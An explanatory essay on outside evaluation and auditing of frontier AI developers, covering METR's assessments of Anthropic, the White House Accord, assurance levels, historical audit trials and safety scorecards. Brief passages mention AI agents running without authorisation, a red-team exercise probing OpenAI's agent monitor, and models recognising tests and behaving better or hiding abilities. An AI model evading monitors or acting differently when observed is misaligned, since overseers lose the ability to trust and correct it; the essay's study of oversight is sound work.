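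A company progressing at 1.97 times its old rate would need only about five and a half days more than a year to achieve what it could in a year at double the rate. Nobody can measure research progress that precisely. If the estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of 0.3, a number invented for illustration, the chance that the true figure was above 2 would be about 46%.

The public wording was therefore accurate as a best guess but misleading about how sure Anthropic was. Readers would probably have concluded that the company was comfortably below the threshold, when its staff thought the company might already have crossed it. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Publishing the estimate with its uncertainty would have been better still, and a rival probably could not have used the number alone.

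METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold by then.

Anthropic deserves some credit for letting this criticism appear, since METR's comparison used non-public information that Anthropic had the right to redact. Anthropic also publicly moved closer to METR's view. In early November it stated in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it stated in an amended filing that it had done so. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It may have reached this view without METR's help, since its first statement came before METR published the review.

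### Estimating how fast Anthropic is progressing

METR published its own assessment on the same day as that review. Its team did the work of about two and a half full-time employees between 12 August and 29 October. It had internal data on computing power, staff numbers, the use of AI and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models. Brinsa reports that Anthropic could turn down individual requests, but that the access was still better than METR had expected. METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself.

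One useful piece of internal information was the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. Outsiders normally see only the release date, but a model can speed up research inside the company long before its release, and some models are never released. METR could use the internal dates to place released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

METR then measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The calculation compares how quickly the score rose in two periods:

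acceleration = (points gained per year since October 2025) ÷ (points gained per year before October 2025)

In the main analysis, this came to 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic would have made as much progress in the past 12 months as it previously made in about 23 months.

The interval understates the uncertainty in the result because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR varied the analysis, for example by changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low or that its models might be less closely tuned to benchmarks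 than those of its rivals.

METR also considered interviews and other internal evidence. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It is unclear how far this estimate applies to work without clear answers, such as deciding which experiment to try next.

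The earlier period might also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would make the later increase look larger. Anthropic's framework sets the threshold by comparing current progress with the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that rate had been 20% higher than the one METR used, an acceleration of 1.9 would become about 1.6. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's estimate is consistent with that view but does not confirm it.

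METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. On that 80% estimate, if the pace of progress had exactly doubled, then without AI it would have risen to about 1.2 times its earlier level. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

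In informal Slack polls, employees voting with emoji estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR considered this very loose evidence. People can do their own tasks much faster without the company improving its models at the same rate, because a quickly written experiment may still have to wait for computing power and may teach the researchers nothing. The difference between 12 and 2 is a reason not to rely on employees' impressions, a kind of evidence METR had already criticised in May.

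### What Anthropic redacted

METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A table in the assessment describes some of the redacted material, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts.

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories progress faster.

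The argument has some force, because information about which algorithms produced the biggest gains would help competitors, and speeding them up could be dangerous if AI is already developing too quickly. But it would also justify withholding much of the evidence the public would need to judge how quickly AI is developing. Readers can't tell whether Anthropic removed only what competitors could use, and METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it.

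*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration of AI development over the next year. This may be the most important finding for anyone deciding how urgently to regulate AI, but it is also one of the hardest to check because Anthropic redacted details about bottlenecks.

METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". A reader who saw the redacted evidence might still not reach METR's conclusion, because much of it, according to METR, had several plausible interpretations. This ambiguity strengthens the case for letting more experts see the evidence, though a single trustworthy reader may be enough when evidence has only one reasonable interpretation.

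On 27 November a UK parliamentary committee asked for the full text. A parliament is a forum in Bovens's sense. If the committee received the text in confidence, its members could judge the redactions without revealing Anthropic's methods to competitors. They would probably need expert help, however, and a British committee has little practical power to make an American company hand over documents.

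Anthropic also limited what METR could investigate. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. This may be more serious than a redaction, because the evaluator has seen what a redaction hides. Outsiders would have needed the same kind of check to judge OpenAI's pledge to its Superalignment team. METR was at least free to disclose that Anthropic had dropped the check.

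### The report on four companies

A review of one company can't show whether its problems are unusual. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. METR assessed the risk, during the four weeks to 16 March, that AI agents working inside the companies might deliberately cause harm, including by running without authorisation.

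METR tested the companies' internal models and could read the models' written reasoning. It also surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about how they used AI at work. It organised the findings around what harm the agents could do, why they might try and whether they would have the opportunity. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's own announcement, says each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose. The companies had no editorial control over the public report.

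The redactions seem to have mattered far less here than in November. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing else important to its conclusions. This may be because a company can explain how it supervises its agents without revealing how it trains its models, while a study of how quickly the company is progressing depends on that training information.

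Companies could also leave the pilot without a public announcement. This may have made it easier to persuade four competitors to join, but it makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose five companies join such a project and two of them have alarming results. If one of those two quietly leaves, readers will see problems at one company in four instead of two in five, and they won't know to ask about the fifth. There is no sign that any company left METR's pilot, but under these terms there wouldn't necessarily be one. Requiring METR to name every company that joins, even if it says nothing else about those that leave, would solve much of this problem.

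METR also took part in a narrower exercise with OpenAI, which it described on 22 October. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks trying to get past the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found a number of new weaknesses. The exercise led OpenAI to act, whereas many published evaluations have no such documented effect. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected the system in use, but METR has not verified this, so outsiders still have to take the company's word for it.

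### Testing by governments

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test companies' models before release. Anthropic says it gives both institutes access to its systems for continuing tests. According to the company, governments bring expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling, and the institutes' work has helped it find and fix weaknesses in its safeguards.

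The government teams mainly test what a model can do and whether someone could get around its safeguards. They may know more than any private evaluator about what terrorists or hostile states are trying to do. But testing a model reveals little about whether the company's risk report describes the evidence fairly. METR could judge that only by comparing the report with internal documents.

The institutes don't need the companies' money, and UK AISI has published unwelcome results, such as its findings on cheating. But they depend on companies for early access to models. Neither institute is a regulator, so one that found a serious danger shortly before a release could warn the company and other parts of government but could not itself order a delay.

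### Whether METR is independent enough

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. The article quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated people they were auditing would normally have to step aside.

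METR has been fairly open about such problems. In the report on four companies, it discussed how its relationships with them had shaped its judgement. In the November assessment, it disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. The review was a sensible precaution, but it can't remove the wider problem that the people best qualified to evaluate a frontier developer are often people the developer would like to hire.

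METR's published criticisms of Anthropic are some evidence against the charge that it is too close to the company to criticise it. In May, METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and in November it suggested that the company had given the public a less informative figure than it could have. In both cases, though, METR agreed that the risk was low, so its record doesn't yet show what would happen if it concluded that a model was too dangerous to use.

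Hill's objection about the authority of embedded evaluators is harder to answer. Amodei proposed that these evaluators verify whether a company follows its safety practices and commitments, and report incidents. METR can only investigate and report, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. METR has said that it did not mean to claim to have audited anything. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, treats third-party assessment as a complement to companies' internal work, not a substitute for it.

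Even a completely independent evaluator would have trouble keeping up with AI development. METR published its conclusions about the models Anthropic had on 15 July 16 weeks later, on 5 November. If Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as before, it made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it would previously have made in about 32. The six METR staff with continuing access may be able to work faster, especially if they can start assessing a model when Anthropic's employees begin to use it.

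## Audit standards and the record of audits in other fields

Reviews like METR's are not yet audits. Other industries have relied on audits for decades, and researchers have measured how often the auditors in those industries reported truthfully.

### What an audit needs

An audit needs a standard specific enough that a company could fail it. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with accounting rules. Nobody can do the same for the claim that an AI model is safe, because there is no agreed rule for how safe a model has to be. But an auditor can check narrower claims, for example that the company ran a certain test before release and followed its own release procedure. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify what a company claims and to compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice.

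The auditor also needs enough evidence to reach a conclusion. If a company withholds some of it, international auditing standards require a financial auditor to qualify the opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar rule for AI, under which an auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refused access without good reason. Under that rule, Anthropic's decision to drop METR's check on how the company divided its computing power would have counted against Anthropic unless it could justify the decision.

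An auditor who depends on a company for income may go easy on it, and one who helped design its controls has a reason to approve of them. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, calls an audit by a contractor such as PwC or Deloitte a "second-party audit". By that definition, an audit commissioned by an AI developer would usually be second-party.

People with the skills to audit AI systems are also scarce. The NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, reported one AI company's observation that talent is concentrated inside private AI labs.

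Finally, the auditor has to publish an opinion that states what the audit covered. Even in finance, where audit reports follow a standard form, the public tends to believe an audit guarantees there was no fraud, while auditors promise much less. Accountants call this difference the expectations gap.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to narrow that gap. Each level indicates how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, which depends mostly on how much the auditor had to take on trust. The level doesn't rate the company itself, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

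| Level | Length of the work | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit could miss | When it might be ready |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Most of what the company says about itself | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Problems outside the samples, undisclosed training, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
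| AAL-3, high | Several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Deception that involves tampered monitoring, tampered hardware or collusion | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | That well-studied cryptography is sound | Methods of evasion that nobody had thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, an auditor might test a model for three weeks and report finding no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor would also repeat some of the company's own tests, interview staff in several departments and check that the audited model is the one customers use. These checks should catch a company that reports only its best results, but not one that keeps a second set of records.

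The higher levels also cover more of the company. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an audit is right about one part of a company but misleading about the whole. An auditor might approve the public version of a model while staff use an internal version with fewer restrictions. The company might loosen a filter the week after the audit. Or it might protect its public service well but leave its model files poorly secured, so a thief could run the model without safeguards.

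As of December 2025, the best outside assessments of frontier developers had reached only AAL-1. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. They made one-time assessments, usually examined a model and rarely the organisation behind it, and worked under confidential contracts that companies could shape. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. This is a generous use of "audit", and they concede that some other fields wouldn't use the term for work at this level.

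METR's later assessment of Anthropic's research speed had some features of AAL-2, such as staff interviews and internal data. It doesn't fit neatly into either level, because METR was not judging how well the company controlled its risks.

The two highest levels are not yet feasible because the auditor would have to rule out things the company might be hiding, such as a secret training run. One way is to account for all of the company's computing power. Suppose a company has 100,000 AI chips, which together provide 876 million chip-hours a year. If the auditor can account for 98% of those hours, the remaining 2% is enough to run 10,000 chips for 73 days. The records therefore have to be almost complete, and the auditor needs proof that nobody has altered them.

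The tools for this are immature. One approach lets auditors run tests inside sealed hardware, so that they can't copy the model and the company can't see the tests. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. AAL-4 would also require unannounced inspections and several audit teams working separately, which is closer to verifying an arms-control treaty than to auditing accounts. Brundage and colleagues describe their dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 as uncertain, and both dates depend on large investments beginning soon.

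The paper roughly estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Frontier developers spend billions on computing power, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to auditing. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

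### What existing standards certify

The best-known certificate already available to AI developers is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It requires an organisation to adopt a policy on AI, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside certifier checks that the organisation has this management system and follows it, then normally returns each year until the certificate expires after three years.

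The standard sets no limit on a model's capabilities. A developer could set a very high threshold for biological risk, follow its own process faithfully and keep its certificate, even if most biologists thought the threshold was reckless. The certificate does exclude some bad cases, such as a company with no process for assessing risks. Certifiers are also accountable to national accreditation bodies, which check their competence, and in 2025 ISO published a separate standard for organisations that certify AI management systems.

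The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework sorts good practice into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A 2024 supplement on generative AI lists 12 risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons, and suggests actions for each. But the framework is voluntary, NIST issues no certificate for it, and each organisation decides how much risk it will accept. If a company says it is "aligned with NIST" without naming the actions it took, the claim is almost impossible to disprove.

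Some newer certificates involve testing the technology. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a joint offering by the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and the company AIUC. It combines a SOC 2 examination, which covers an organisation's controls over matters such as data security, with AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents that includes quarterly technical tests. Repeated testing is an improvement on a three-year certificate because AI products change often, but the tests cover the agent and not its developer.

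Audit standards for frontier developers are partial. STREAM covers only the reporting of chemical and biological tests, and there is still no standard for embedded evaluators. The companies in the White House Accord have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, so they will help write the rules for their own audits.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the two-page text calls for four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent "auditor or evaluator" to assess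 it, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described it as a start.

On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on board review is weaker, since each company "will aim" to have a board committee meet by 31 January to review its compliance.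 *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes this wording of the White House statement from a Reuters report.

The companies face no penalty for missing a date. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which calls the accord "nonbinding". Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on 31 December and keep its promise without ever receiving an opinion. Any opinion goes to the board committee, so the public may learn only that an audit took place.

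The dates are also in an odd order, because the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards. An early start could help if the auditors notice gaps while the companies can still fill them. But an auditor who helps write a company's standards should not later decide whether they are good enough.

Still, the dates make the promise easier to check. On 1 January 2027 a journalist can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, and a refusal would be informative.

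### Who checks the auditors

Avani Desai argues that the accord leaves a large gap by calling for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with reports of very different quality. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026), written for employers who use AI products, also notes that the accord names no auditors.

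Desai has a commercial interest in closing the gap. As her article discloses, she runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance. Schellman issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, asked for rules for auditors in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). According to the article's summary, a credible market would protect careful auditors "from being undercut by those who don't" do the work properly. A-LIGN sells ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 services, and Sullivan is its vice president of strategy and innovation, according to its staff profile, *Patrick Sullivan*.

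That interest is a weak reason to doubt the diagnosis, because anyone can check it against a two-page document. People outside the audit business have also asked for accreditation. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* describes researcher Deborah Raji's 2021 plan for a national incident-reporting system and an independent board that would certify auditors, set standards and oversee their work. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme with specialist grades.

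The commercial interest matters more for the remedy. If accreditation rewarded experience with financial or security audits, it could favour firms that are good at checking records over small groups that know how to test whether a model is hiding its abilities. Desai accepts that an audit needs both kinds of expertise and that neither qualifies someone to assess everything. She also warns that an expensive process could shut out smaller developers.

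In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. The US Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers, inspects and disciplines the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI.

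There is some evidence that inspection improves audits. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, comparing those that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board could inspect with those whose governments kept its inspectors out. Auditors whom the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls, though other differences between the countries may explain this. The threat of inspection doesn't prevent all bad work. In 2023 the board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed, although they pick many of the riskier ones.

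### A randomised trial of auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* describes the two-year trial, which covered 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat.

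About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent engineers to re-measure a random sample of their readings. In the second year they also tied the auditors' pay to how accurate those readings were. The researchers took separate measurements of what the plants in both groups were emitting.

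Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but the true figure was 59%. The auditors' readings tended to fall just below the limit.

A pass from one of these auditors was almost no evidence that a plant complied. In a group of 100 plants with 59 over the limit, the auditors would report seven and pass the other 93. Even if they were right about all seven, 52 of the 93 plants that passed would also be over the limit. A pass would therefore lower the estimated chance that a plant was breaking the rule from 59% to only 56%.

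Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more honestly at the plants where the researchers had changed the rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

The plants' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. If emissions followed a bell curve, a change of that size would move a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. This is a modest improvement, but the researchers had changed only the auditing. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment as policy.

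Every plant in the new system got all four changes, so the trial can't show which mattered most. Random re-measurement was probably important, because it makes large-scale falsification risky. If engineers repeat one reading in five, an auditor who falsifies five readings has a 67% chance of having at least one of them repeated.

Gujarat's approach is difficult to apply to AI. Gujarat had a numerical limit and instruments that could measure against it, whereas two honest testers can get different results from the same AI model if they prompt it differently. A second team's disagreement would therefore be weaker evidence that the auditor had lied. Gujarat also had many qualified auditors. If only three organisations are able to audit a frontier developer, the company can get to know all of them, and random assignment provides less protection. Finally, a factory owner might arrange for lower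 emissions during an inspection, but an AI model might itself recognise that it is being tested and behave better.

Another difference is that the regulator could order a plant to close or have its electricity and water cut off, so an honest report could cost the owner a lot of money. An auditor hired under the White House Accord reports to a company that can ignore the findings. The trial doesn't show whether honest reports would have reduced pollution if nobody could punish the polluters.

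Some of the changes would still be easy to copy. Six companies could pay into a common fund, and somebody else could use it to pay the auditors. Anthropic says it would prefer pooled funding, and Brundage and colleagues would require at AAL-3 that somebody other than the audited company pay the auditors. A second team could repeat a random sample of an auditor's tests with the same settings. Neither change requires agreement on how safe a model has to be.

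### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, shows how little a legal duty to commission audits can achieve when companies decide whether it applies to them. Employers who use certain automated tools to select people for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias within the year before they use it. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

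For a tool that accepts or rejects people, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum. An employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.4 could meet its duties under this law just by publishing the number, though it might face a lawsuit under other laws.

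In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and the required notices from 13 (3.3%).

Researchers studying New York City's law on automated hiring tools could not conclude that employers without a published audit report had broken it. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers make that assessment themselves. An employer that gets an embarrassing audit result can decide that its recruiters don't rely on the tool enough for the law to apply. The researchers call the absence of a report "null compliance", because it doesn't show whether an employer obeyed the law or broke it. The same problem arises with system cards when readers can't tell whether a company ran a test.

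In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported on how well the city was enforcing the law. The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department relied on complaints, and it had received only two in about two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, three-quarters of the calls never reached the right department.

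Relying on complaints was unlikely to work, because rejected applicants usually don't know that software made the decision. The fines are also small, at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for a later one. A large employer might reasonably expect an audit to cost more than a fine.

The White House Accord avoids part of this problem because six companies signed it by name, so none can plausibly claim that it doesn't apply to them. They still have plenty of freedom over what their auditors examine. The accord is otherwise weaker than the city's law, which at least defines what the auditor must calculate, requires publication and provides for fines.

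### Whether audits can legitimise poor practice

A weak audit may be worse than none if it persuades people to stop looking for problems. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* calls this practice "audit-washing". The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

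Companies can also misuse a competent audit. *Outsider Oversight*, a paper on how to design an audit system, notes that companies had already done this with AI hiring tools, and that they can also ignore audit results they don't like. In January 2021 HireVue, which sold software for assessing job candidates, publicised an outside audit as evidence that its algorithms were fair. The auditor had examined one use of the product, its ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. Critics objected that the company's announcement made the finding sound much broader.

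Brundage and colleagues expect that audits will also help companies show in court that they took reasonable care, and they count this as a reason for companies to take part. That would be a fair reward for passing a demanding audit. But if courts gave the same credit for a three-week AAL-1 audit, a developer could reduce its liability without making its systems safer, and the people it harmed would be worse off than if there had been no audit.

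Supporters of auditing can reply that the alternative is to rely on the companies' own reports, and that tests by government institutes have already led developers to fix problems before release. The trial in Gujarat partly supports both sides. Audits under the old system made illegal pollution look legal for years, but the same kind of audit made plants cleaner under the new one, so the harm came from how the state had arranged the auditing and could be corrected.

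Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, makes the more limited claim that audits produce information for others to act on. In his view, how well they do this depends on the auditor's independence, access and methods, and on policies that secure them. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, three American states have begun to enact such policies for frontier models.

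Even strict auditors will probably publish mostly favourable opinions about AI developers. Brundage and colleagues expect companies to have a chance to fix problems before the report comes out. Fixing them first is good for safety, but readers may not be able to tell a demanding auditor from a lenient one, since both end up approving the company. Auditors could show the difference by also publishing how many serious problems they found at first and how many of those the company corrected.

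## Scorecards and tests by researchers without company access

Some outsiders assess AI developers without asking permission, by grading public documents and survey answers or by testing products that anyone can use. Developers can't veto or redact the findings, and those that refuse to cooperate are still graded.

Researchers without company access see much less than those who have it. People who test public products don't have to rely on the company's own account, but they usually can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or a separate filter, and they can't test the models that staff use internally. METR discovered that Anthropic's private report was less definite than its public one, which it couldn't have done without access to the private report.

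### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its AI Safety Index. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public sources and a 35-question survey. A panel of seven experts then used it to grade the companies. The panel included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Grades run from F (0) to A+ (4.3).

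| Company | Overall grade | Score | Score in December 2025 | Governance and accountability | Information sharing | Existential safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.67 | B | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.31 | C | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 2.08 | C− | B− | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.10 | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | 1.12 | F | D | F |
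| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | 0.98 | D− | D | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.17 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 1.02 | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | new | F | D− | F |

The governance domain covers a company's legal structure, its whistleblowing policy and its treatment of employees who raise concerns. The reviewers had little to read about DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, and they disagreed about how to interpret that. Some found almost nothing to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation at these companies.

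### How reviewers arrive at the grades

Each reviewer grades the companies only in domains that match their expertise. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averages the six domain grades. It sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer might grade Anthropic's governance mainly on its Long-Term Benefit Trust and another mainly on its whistleblowing policy. This lets experts concentrate on what they think matters most, but nobody else can work out how the evidence led them to a grade.

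The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, which can hide disagreement among reviewers. A company averages 2.0 if six reviewers all give it a C, but also if three give it an A and three give it an F. Confidentiality may help reviewers to be frank, but the institute could publish the spread of grades without naming anyone.

Small differences between scores mean little. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C because its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. (One passage of the institute's report still gives it a C+.) Even if all seven reviewers had graded a domain, a B instead of a C from one of them would have raised OpenAI's overall score by about 0.02, probably enough to restore the C+. The institute had also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, since the previous edition. By contrast, the gap of more than two points between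 Anthropic and Mistral would remain after almost any change in method.

A high score reflects both disclosure and safety, and the two are hard to separate. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and most of the others depend on what companies have disclosed. The main exception is the "current harms" domain, which uses outside benchmarks and reports of real incidents. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. A careful but secretive company could therefore score worse than a careless one that publishes impressive documents.

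Two of the information-sharing indicators are harder to defend. One gives credit for answering the institute's own survey, and the other for endorsing a statement the institute promotes. That statement, from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Five of the nine companies answered the survey. xAI, which had answered for earlier editions, did not, and it missed a D− by 0.05 points. If reviewers had weighted the ten information-sharing indicators equally, full marks for answering would have added about 0.07 points to its overall score. Answering could therefore have raised xAI's failing grade to a D−, although reviewers also found serious problems with its products.

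The survey gives outsiders information they would otherwise lack. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after "some period of broad internal use" of the model. No other company explained how its external testing related to internal use. The institute then recommended that OpenAI assess these risks before broad internal use. OpenAI received this specific criticism because it had answered the question, so companies may learn that leaving such questions blank is safer.

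The institute also advocates for AI regulation, and launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for it in February 2026. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the press release for the previous edition, quoted the institute's president, Max Tegmark, saying that American AI companies "remain less regulated than restaurants". The institute therefore has a motive to show that voluntary efforts are failing. This is a reason to be cautious about how low the grades are, but less of a reason to doubt how the companies rank. The panel assigned the grades, and the institute published the evidence so that others could judge it, but the institute chose both the panel and the indicators.

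Mistral objected that the index penalises open-source efforts, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The objection has some merit. One indicator covers whether a company prevents customers from retraining a model to remove its safeguards. Preventing this is very difficult once anyone can download the model. No indicator gives credit for releasing a model that outsiders can study on their own computers. However, Mistral has also published no safety framework, which its openness does not explain.

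### Why ratings disagree

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed only the frameworks. Their organisation, the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%. The scores predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy.

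The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence had earlier given Anthropic 82% and Google DeepMind 75% for following the British government's recommended practices. SaferAI rated Anthropic lower because it compared a young industry with what regulators expect of nuclear power stations, not because Anthropic had become much worse. A score of 34% or 82% therefore means little to a reader who doesn't know the standard behind it.

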